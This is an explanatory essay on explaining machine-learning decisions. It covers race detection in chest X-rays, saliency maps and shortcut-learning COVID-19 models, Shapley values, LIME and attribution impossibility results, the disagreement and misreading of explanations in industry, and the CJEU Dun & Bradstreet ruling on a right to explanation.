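These results rule out each suspected factor as the whole explanation, but not a combination of many weak cues, which Gichoya and colleagues accept could be part of the answer. Weak cues can add up quickly. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), a program told Black and White patients apart with an AUC of 0.74 from their vital signs alone. One of the 2022 results also fits the others poorly. When Gichoya's team trained a network on data in which each group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. A smaller training set might account for that, but disease may also contribute more than it appears from the table.

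### How much later work has explained

The brightness of an X-ray carries part of the signal about a patient's race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced almost 300,000 images to the share of pixels with each shade of grey, which removes every shape. From these shares alone, a model made of decision trees separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. The X-ray machine's settings don't seem to account for the rest of the signal, because a network given the full images still reached 0.99 when the researchers used only images from one model of scanner, with the voltage fixed and the exposure kept within a narrow range.

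The way staff take and process an X-ray also affects race predictions. William Lotter, a researcher at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, reported in 2024 that contrast, field of view and beam direction all influence these predictions on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Staff usually send the beam from back to front if a patient can stand, and from front to back, often with a portable machine, if the patient is too ill. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), front-to-back images had more than three times the odds of showing consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. If one group of patients has more bedside X-rays than another, beam direction gives a network information about both race and illness. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, count beam direction among the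 major contributors to race detection.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to search for the cue. Their system compares small samples from two groups of X-rays, describes possible differences in words, and scores each description against all the images. They gave it X-rays that a race-detecting network had confidently labelled White or Asian. The system mostly proposed differences in medical devices, such as the position of a breathing tube, and described the Asian patients' X-rays as normal more often. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race detection. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because the network was only about 75% accurate and the system's top proposal was right less than half the time on a benchmark with known answers.

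X-rays also contain information about people's social circumstances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) predicted whether patients under 65 had public or private insurance, using only images with no abnormal finding. The best AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a model that used age, race and sex. As with race, blacking out any one part of the image made little difference. The cause could be equipment, positioning, or the effect of stress and poor nutrition on the body, but the study does not establish which.

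Researchers have had more success finding what models rely on in heart scans. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) trained a network that told Black and White people apart with 96% accuracy in heart MRI scans from a single site in England. Accuracy fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when they blurred only the heart. The cue therefore lay mostly outside the heart, and heatmaps highlighted the fat under the skin and distortions produced by the scanner. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that race prediction was less accurate, did not carry over well to another institution, and seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

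Researchers can name several cues that help models detect race from chest X-rays, but nobody has shown that together they produce an AUC of 0.98. Researchers can weaken the signal without identifying it. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), a program altered X-rays to resemble those of another racial group, and a race detector that had scored above 0.96 did much worse on the altered images. Sutariya and Petersen used a simpler method, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. This slightly reduced the AUC for reading race from their diagnostic network at a second hospital, from 0.62 to 0.59, and diagnosis was almost as accurate as before.

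### Whether diagnostic models rely on race

A hospital's concern is whether a model that diagnoses disease treats some patients worse. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that models more often wrongly declared patients healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The race-detection study offered a possible mechanism, since a model that can detect race might use it as a shortcut. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that some of the same researchers found support for this in 2024. The models best at predicting demographic traits also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups.

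Research on newer models makes the shortcut explanation less convincing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied large networks that turn an X-ray into a list of numbers, which a simple model then uses to make a diagnosis. They could predict whether a patient was Black or White from these numbers with an average AUC of 0.83. When they subtracted the part of each number that race predicted and retrained the diagnostic model, its AUC fell by only 0.0015, compared with 0.018 when they did the same for heart failure. A more flexible network could still recover race from what was left, but a more thorough removal also had a much smaller effect for race than for heart failure.

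In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) located the gap between groups more precisely. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which the result counts as positive. Suppose two healthy patients in one group score 0.2 and 0.4, and two sick patients score 0.6 and 0.8. In another group, every score is 0.15 higher, so the healthy patients score 0.35 and 0.55. The model ranks the sick patients above the healthy ones in both groups, but a threshold of 0.5 produces one false alarm in the second group and none in the first.

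Something close to this happened in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, none of the models showed a statistically significant racial difference in ranking. At the shared threshold, however, 107 models had significantly different false-positive rates between racial groups in one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. In the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of six. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they processed the images with a network whose parameters were random, so the pattern doesn't depend on the network having learned about race beforehand.

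A hospital can find this kind of gap by counting errors in each group, and can try to reduce it by changing the threshold, even if nobody knows how the model detects race. Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, without using the patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues had recommended audits by race, sex and age, and the later results strengthen the case for them.

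### How a saliency map marks the important pixels

Doctors who want to know what a network responded to often get a *saliency map*, a heatmap laid over the image. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which 37% of radiology studies of diagnostic tests included some form of explanation, and calls saliency maps the most common form.

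The simplest method reuses the mathematics of training. A program keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the output:

Mᵢ = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Here S is the network's score for, say, pneumonia, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and Mᵢ is how strongly the map marks that pixel. If brightening one pixel slightly would raise the score by 0.03 and brightening another by the same amount would lower it by 0.01, the map marks the first pixel three times as strongly. The program repeats this for every pixel and turns the results into colours. *Grad-CAM*, the method Lee and colleagues used on heart scans, makes a similar calculation for a late layer of the network. Each position in that layer covers a larger area of the image, so the map shows broad patches of colour.

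Another method, described in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. If covering the top of the left lung lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, and covering the heart lowers it only to 0.78, the map marks the lung strongly and the heart faintly. The method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to process the image again for every region.

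Either kind of map shows where the network is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. If a patch over the lung is bright, the network could be responding to diseased tissue, the contrast of the image or the edge of a rib. Gichoya and colleagues learned very little from the maps about race detection. Even when they covered the marked regions, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher. Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, tried eight methods on the same problem. They tested whether the marked 30% of the image was enough by itself to predict race, and whether removing that 30% caused the network to predict wrongly. Only one method, RISE, passed both tests.

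### Maps that ignore the model

Some saliency maps have a more basic fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image network and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that shows what it relies on should change completely. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

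The unchanged maps still looked convincing because they traced the outlines in the picture, as an edge detector would. A doctor could easily take a map that outlines a lung as confirmation that a diagnostic model was using sensible evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn, and again some methods produced similar maps. Passing these checks doesn't make a map faithful, since a map can depend on the parameters and still mark the wrong pixels. But a hospital can ask a supplier whether its method passes, and reject the method if it doesn't.

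### The COVID-19 models that used the wrong cues

An investigation can succeed if it treats a saliency map as a lead to follow up. Early in the pandemic, many developers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources would help a network get the right answer.

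In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps, which often marked areas outside the lungs, such as the edges of the image and the small letters that staff add to show left and right. They also trained a second network to alter X-rays from uninfected patients until they resembled those from infected patients, and vice versa, and examined the changes. Finally, they edited X-rays themselves. Swapping the letter markers between images, for instance, changed the diagnosis score, which showed that the markers were affecting the output. The position of the patient's shoulders was another shortcut.

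*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes the same problem in an earlier study by John Zech and colleagues, in which a network predicted pneumonia partly by recognising where the X-ray came from. Using the source is sensible if one hospital has much sicker patients, but it provides no information about the individual patient in the image.

DeGrave and colleagues had two advantages over the researchers studying race. They mainly suspected visible objects in particular places, which they could move or swap, whereas information about race is spread through the whole image. They also knew something was wrong because performance dropped at other hospitals. Race detection works almost as well at a new hospital, so researchers get no such warning.

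### Whether a clinic needs explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that doctors should care more about whether a system works than about how it works. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still use lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of why it helps. Some plausible medical theories have also turned out to be wrong. London therefore wants careful tests of a system's accuracy on a specific task, and warns that demanding explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

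Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. A doctor who sees a heatmap has to guess what the network found in the bright area, and people tend to guess that it found what they would have looked for. The three researchers recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner were later among the researchers who could not explain how X-ray models detect race.

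Critics reply that a test only covers what somebody thought to test. *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics* describes a skin-cancer network that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors had placed rulers beside lesions that already worried them. The network would miss cancers in photographs without rulers. Testing it on such photographs would reveal the error, but the tester would first have to suspect the rulers. As with the asthma error in the pneumonia models, testing at another hospital may not help if doctors there also use rulers this way.

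The X-ray evidence partly supports both sides. Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues work out which shortcuts the COVID-19 networks used, but a test at other hospitals showed how badly the networks failed. Radiologists thought detecting race from X-rays was impossible, so for years nobody checked whether models could do it, which is the kind of gap the critics have in mind. Yet researchers uncovered the ability by training networks to predict race, and they could not explain it with the tools they tried afterwards. Current explanation tools therefore cannot replace testing and are most useful for suggesting what to test next.

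How much a doctor needs an explanation also depends on the task. According to *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (2022), a doctor doesn't need to understand a network that outlines the heart in a scan, because anyone trained to read the scan can see whether the outline is right. A diagnosis or prediction based on the image is harder to check and needs more explanation. Vedaldi's mammogram network would be even harder to check by eye, but a trial following thousands of women for years could show how many of those it flags later develop cancer. That would give a woman a reliable figure for her risk, but her doctor still couldn't tell her whether the network had detected an early tumour, a lasting feature of her tissue or a quirk of the imaging machine.

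## A loan score divided among its inputs

The researchers who studied X-ray models struggled to name the cues their networks used, partly because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The facts in a loan or job application already have names, such as income, age and postcode. An investigator can change one of them, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The Economist's *For Artificial Intelligence To Thrive, It Must Explain Itself* (2018) described how Anupam Datta, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tests systems this way.

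### Changing one input at a time

Datta's example is a removals firm whose automated system scores job applicants on age, sex, weightlifting ability, marital status and education. If the system approves few women, it may be marking them down for their sex, or it may be marking down anyone who can't lift heavy furniture. The firm's hiring records can't show which, because the men in them can usually lift more and also get more of the jobs.

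*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives numbers for this example. An analyst finds that the system approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces the entry for sex in every woman's application with a random one, leaves the other entries unchanged and runs the system again, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing weightlifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability affects the decisions much more than sex does. This difference matters legally in the United States, where an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

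The general measure is:

influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here Q is the quantity the analyst cares about, such as the share of women approved. X stands for the real applications, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same applications with random values in place of input i. If Q is the gap in approval rates between men and women, the analyst can use the measure to find which inputs produce the gap, even if sex is not one of them. For a single applicant, the analyst can calculate how likely a random replacement is to reverse the decision.

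As The Economist pointed out, the test shows which inputs matter but not how the system uses them. It also can't show whether the firm needs such strong lifters, or whether anyone intended the result. The tester must be able to run the system on invented applications, which a lender or an auditor can do but a refused customer usually can't.

Changing one input at a time can also miss the reason for a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. She stays approved if a tester lowers only her income or only her savings. Each input appears to have no influence, although together they are the whole reason for the approval. Datta and colleagues therefore also change inputs in groups and measure how much each input adds to different groups. One way they suggest to average the results is the *Shapley value*.

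### How Shapley values divide the credit

The Shapley value comes from the mathematics of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. When it explains a model, the inputs are the players. The winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time, in random order, and recording how far each detail moves the expected score. An input's Shapley value is the average movement it causes over all possible orders:

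φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the credit that input i receives, which can be negative.
- d is the total number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the expected output when i is known too.
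- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all those below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

The first bracket is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. The second bracket is the difference i makes once those inputs are known.

This division has some advantages. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same credit, and an input that never makes a difference gets none. In the example, income and savings now both get some credit.

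The amount of computation grows quickly, because the number of sets doubles with every extra input. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets. *SHAP*, a widely used program, estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Scott Lundberg introduced it in 2017 with Su-In Lee, who later worked on the COVID-19 X-ray study.

The harder problem is defining v(S). A loan model can't run on a partial application, so the software has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. There is more than one reasonable way to do this, and the choice can change the explanation.

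### Two explanations of one loan decision

Suppose a model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant's income is high and refuses it (output 0) if it is low. The model also receives the applicant's postcode but does not use it. In the lender's data, half the applicants have a high income and live in an expensive postcode, and the other half have a low income and live in a cheap one. The average output is therefore 0.5. An applicant with a high income and an expensive postcode gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this 0.5 has to be divided between income and postcode.

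When the income is unknown, the software can fill in the income of a random applicant from any postcode, which treats the two inputs as independent. Or it can draw only from applicants with this postcode, which preserves the correlation in the data. The table shows the expected output in each case.

| Known inputs | Inputs varied independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
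| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the postcode alone is known. If the software treats the inputs as independent, a high postcode gives no information about income, so the expected output stays at 0.5. If the software accounts for the correlation, a high postcode implies a high income, and the model is certain to approve.

With two inputs, there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of ½. When the inputs vary independently, the credits are:

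- Income: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Postcode: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

When the software respects the correlation, they are:

- Income: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- Postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Researchers describe the first answer as true to the model and the second as true to the data. The first correctly shows that changing the postcode would never change this model's output. But to calculate it, the software has to run the model on rich people in cheap postcodes, who do not exist in the data. That does no harm here because the rule is simple and known. A black box trained on the same data would have had no examples of such people, so its output for them could be almost anything.

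The second answer avoids these imaginary people, and it correctly reflects that anyone who knows the postcode can predict the decision perfectly. But it credits an input that the model ignores. It would also give the same 0.25 to each input if a different model ignored income and approved people on postcode alone. Varying the inputs independently would tell the two models apart, because the postcode-only model would get 0 for income and 0.5 for postcode.

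The difference would matter a great deal to an applicant with a low income and a cheap postcode. The signs reverse for her, so the first method attributes her refusal entirely to her income, while the second attributes half of it to her postcode. The second explanation might lead her to move house, but the model would still refuse her. It might also lead her to suspect discrimination by neighbourhood. Although the model ignores postcodes, the lender does refuse everyone in the cheap ones. If those areas are home mainly to one ethnic group, a regulator would want to know about that effect.

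There are other options. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value. Some fill in unknown inputs from a fixed reference case. If the reference is an applicant who is low on both inputs, income gets a credit of 1 for the approval. If the reference applicant is high on both, income gets 0 because there is no difference to explain.

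Correlated inputs can also be given credit as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that dividing credit among single inputs can fail even for very simple models with just one group of correlated inputs, and develops a method based on groups instead. Both methods in the table give income and postcode a combined credit of 0.5. This group credit is less ambiguous, but the applicant can't learn from it which of the two to change.

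### LIME and the meaning of "nearby"

LIME, another popular method, explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the black box's behavior near it. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the black box on each. It then finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the weights in that sum as the explanation.

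The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000, and the applicant earns £60,000. If the copies earn between £55,000 and £65,000, the model approves all of them, and LIME gives income a weight of zero. If they earn between £10,000 and £110,000, the model refuses some of them, and income gets a positive weight. SHAP would attribute the approval entirely to income if it varied the inputs independently. LIME's zero weight and SHAP's attribution are both correct, because a small change in income would not affect the decision, but income is what separates this applicant from those the model refuses.

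### What the impossibility result covers

For many methods and models, an attribution does not reliably predict what would happen if an input changed, although people often read it that way. A large positive credit for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, and zero credit for postcode does not guarantee that the score would stay the same at another address. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this.

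The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions. First, the credits must add up to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of comparison cases. Second, if the model adds together a separate function of each input, each input must get the credit it would get if it were the only input. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one.

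The theorem covers questions about how the output would change if an input, or a group of inputs, changed within a chosen range around the case. Examples are whether an applicant should raise or lower a figure to improve her score, and whether an input that should have no effect changes the score at all. The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near this case and quite differently elsewhere, such as a neural network of reasonable size.

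The reason is easiest to see in a model with income as its only input. Suppose the applicant scores 0.6 and the average is 0.5. Since the credits must add up to the difference, income gets 0.1, however the model behaves near her income. Earning slightly more could raise her score in one model and lower it in another, but income would get the same credit in both, so nobody could tell from the credit which model the lender was using. If the average were also 0.6, income would get zero credit even if a small raise would change her score sharply.

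Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by two rates: how often a person answers yes when yes is correct, and how often the person answers no when no is correct. The rates add up to 100% for someone who flips a coin (50% on each) and for someone who always answers yes (100% and 0%). No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model. It doesn't apply to models that are simple weighted sums, where these methods give the right answer. Nor does it cover LIME or plain gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes but can mislead about larger ones. The theorem also doesn't affect the use of Shapley values to divide the difference between one score and the average, which they do by definition.

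A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained the networks' outputs for 20 test cases per dataset. To find the true answers, they moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method did about as well as guessing on images.

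As a remedy, they propose running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For a model with ten inputs whose output can't jump abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether 5% changes to the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The check would catch more than 90% of models that respond this much and raise no false alarms. A specific question takes far fewer runs. To find out whether an extra £5,000 of income would have changed a refusal, a lender can enter the higher figure and run the model once.

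### When the explanations disagree

Data scientists often use several explanation methods on the same decision and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another, and would have trusted the model's prediction only with the first. Judging an explanation by whether it looks right is risky, because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something strange would look wrong.

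The interviewees expected different methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They did not expect the numbers to match, since SHAP's credits and LIME's weights measure different things. The researchers turned the expected kinds of agreement into scores and compared six methods on several models and datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants using 20 inputs, and another used seven inputs to describe defendants assessed with COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was sometimes worse on the loan data, perhaps because it had more inputs to rank.

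In a second study, the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose a version of SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and almost as many concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to settle these, five had no clear way to settle them, and only two suggested measuring how well an explanation matched the model.

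Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods has failed, as the £60,000 applicant shows. The problem arises when an organisation picks one explanation and presents it as *the* reason. The impossibility result also makes the preference for SHAP questionable, at least when people use SHAP to predict the effect of changing an input. A malicious user, who could be the model's own builder, can also exploit disagreement to mislead people. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found this for explanations that describe what change to the inputs would have reversed the decision.

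### Charts that data scientists misread

Even one explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know how to read it. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts of a black-box model. The other six used a generalized additive model, or GAM, the readable kind that Caruana's team had built for pneumonia. Caruana also worked on this study.

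The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something was wrong. One of the other seven said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Another planted problem resembled the example of income and postcode. The data recorded each person's education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Each version got only part of the credit, so each looked less important than education really was. Three participants noticed this, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found two or three of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at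 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP simply because it was public and popular.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations, with the least important inputs labelled as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops the GAM software, but they had registered their comparisons in advance.

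### Who gets to see the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were the engineers who had built the models. The people affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation, although European data-protection law gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

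One company in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Before a model went into use, risk analysts checked its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the inputs a person would use. The company also turned the values into percentages, allowing statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Support staff could use these figures, but the company did not yet show them to customers as reasons.

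Such percentages sound more definite than they are. In the earlier example, the refused applicant would learn either that her income accounted for 100% of the decision or that her postcode accounted for half of it, depending on how the software filled in unknown inputs. A percentage also doesn't show how far the applicant's score is from the average. If the score is almost exactly average, 55% of the difference is a very small amount.

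The company preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally judged explanations by whether experts thought they were good. This helps when the expert knows the data well, but it can hide what is unusual about a model. Showing explanations to customers was also difficult because some took a long time to compute and there was a risk of exposing private information. Some organisations did not know what they wanted explanations for, and sometimes an explanation was just a formality. A year later, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), based on a workshop of researchers, policymakers and industry experts, still concluded that explanation methods were not providing transparency to outsiders.

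More recent studies show wider use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research since 2023 and finds that companies are now building explanation tools into their daily work, including product audits. It also finds that practitioners increasingly adapt the results of SHAP and LIME to show the inputs and outputs that matter most to their audience, but still lack support in using the tools appropriately. For language software, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that every industry expert interviewed used attribution methods, mostly for sorting text into categories. This experience does not carry over easily to the newest systems, because SHAP and LIME need too much computing power and memory to apply directly to large language models.

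Wider use has not necessarily led to better decisions. In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The participants judged whether cases were risky, with or without an explanation of the model's score. Over 3,735 case reviews, none of the versions improved their performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. This is dangerous for an operator that relies on human reviewers to catch the model's mistakes, because a more confident reviewer may be less inclined to question a wrong score. Standard technical measures of explanation quality also failed to predict which explanations the reviewers would find clear or useful. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

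### Finding errors in models and records

The tools are more useful for finding mistakes, because even a rough attribution can give an engineer a list of places to check. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed one company that was training models to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video. Heatmaps showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The company could then decide whether to accept that cue or train the model differently.

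Attributions can expose errors in the data in the same way. Most participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed the false ages, but without a chart they would have had little reason to look at 38-year-olds. One survey participant wrote, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Anyone who then checks the records can see that far too many high earners are listed as exactly 38.

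Datta and colleagues suggest a similar use for individuals, since a wrong entry in someone's file may cause a refusal. If a lender tells a refused applicant that a bankruptcy counted heavily against her, and she has never been bankrupt, it doesn't matter much whether the bankruptcy's share was 40% or 60%. The lender can correct the entry and run the model again. But she can point out the mistake only if the lender tells her which entries it used.

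## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain

A customer may have to go to court to learn which entries in her file led to a refusal. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, saying she was not creditworthy enough. The company relied on an automated assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment firm then called Bisnode. CK's attempt to find out how the firm had assessed her led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what a company must explain about an automated decision.

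### What the scoring company told her

CK knew only that the phone company had refused her and on what grounds. The company knew which assessment it had bought and how it had used that assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had the data about CK and the calculation method, which it treated as a trade secret. The phone company probably could not have explained the assessment even if it had wanted to.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The firm appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about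 her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the firm had arrived at her score, and that the firm had not given adequate reasons for withholding its logic.

Telling a customer that several facts had equal weight explains little about her score. Suppose a firm rates each customer's age, sex and address from 1 (good) to 5 (bad) and averages the ratings. A customer with 2 for age, 2 for sex and 5 for address scores 3. The firm can truthfully tell her that all three facts had equal weight, but she still won't know that her address made her score worse.

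CK also had reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The firm maintained that its automated rating showed her to be especially creditworthy, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later took up the case. Because the phone company had concluded the opposite, the court thought it highly likely that the firm's account was false. The rating may instead have been good, and the phone company may have misread it or set an unusually strict standard. CK could not tell which explanation was right, because each company held part of the evidence.

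The 2019 ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act. It considered the firm's explanation sufficient, although the firm had added nothing since losing in court. CK challenged this refusal before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, which then had to specify exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose. The court appointed a university professor as its expert, who asked for at least:

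- the facts about CK that went into the calculation, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- a formula that produces her score when someone enters the right numbers;
- the number the firm had assigned to each fact;
- the ranges within which different facts get the same number, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted to check that the formula was the real one. Dun & Bradstreet would have to list at least 100 other people's scores from around the same time and show that the formula produced those too, although the court could choose a smaller sample of at least 25 to be worked through in full. If doubts remained, an expert would examine the firm's computer systems. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation is faithful, because a firm that could invent a formula to fit one customer would struggle to invent one that also fits 100 other people. But the test would reveal those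 people's data and the firm's method, so in February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU answered three years later that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the company used. The judges reasoned that the explanation serves people's GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, which is hard to do without knowing why a decision was made. A company cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse not to explain.

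The firm cannot meet this duty by handing over the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the firm could tell her that an address rated 2 would have improved her score from 3 to 2. It can find this out by rerunning the calculation with the new address, so it needs no attribution method. But the firm still decides which changes to report, and it could leave out an embarrassing result, such as the effect of changing her sex.

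The CJEU also said that if the Vienna court found that the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the firm would have to explain the difference. CK could use her separate right of access to personal data to obtain the assessment itself.

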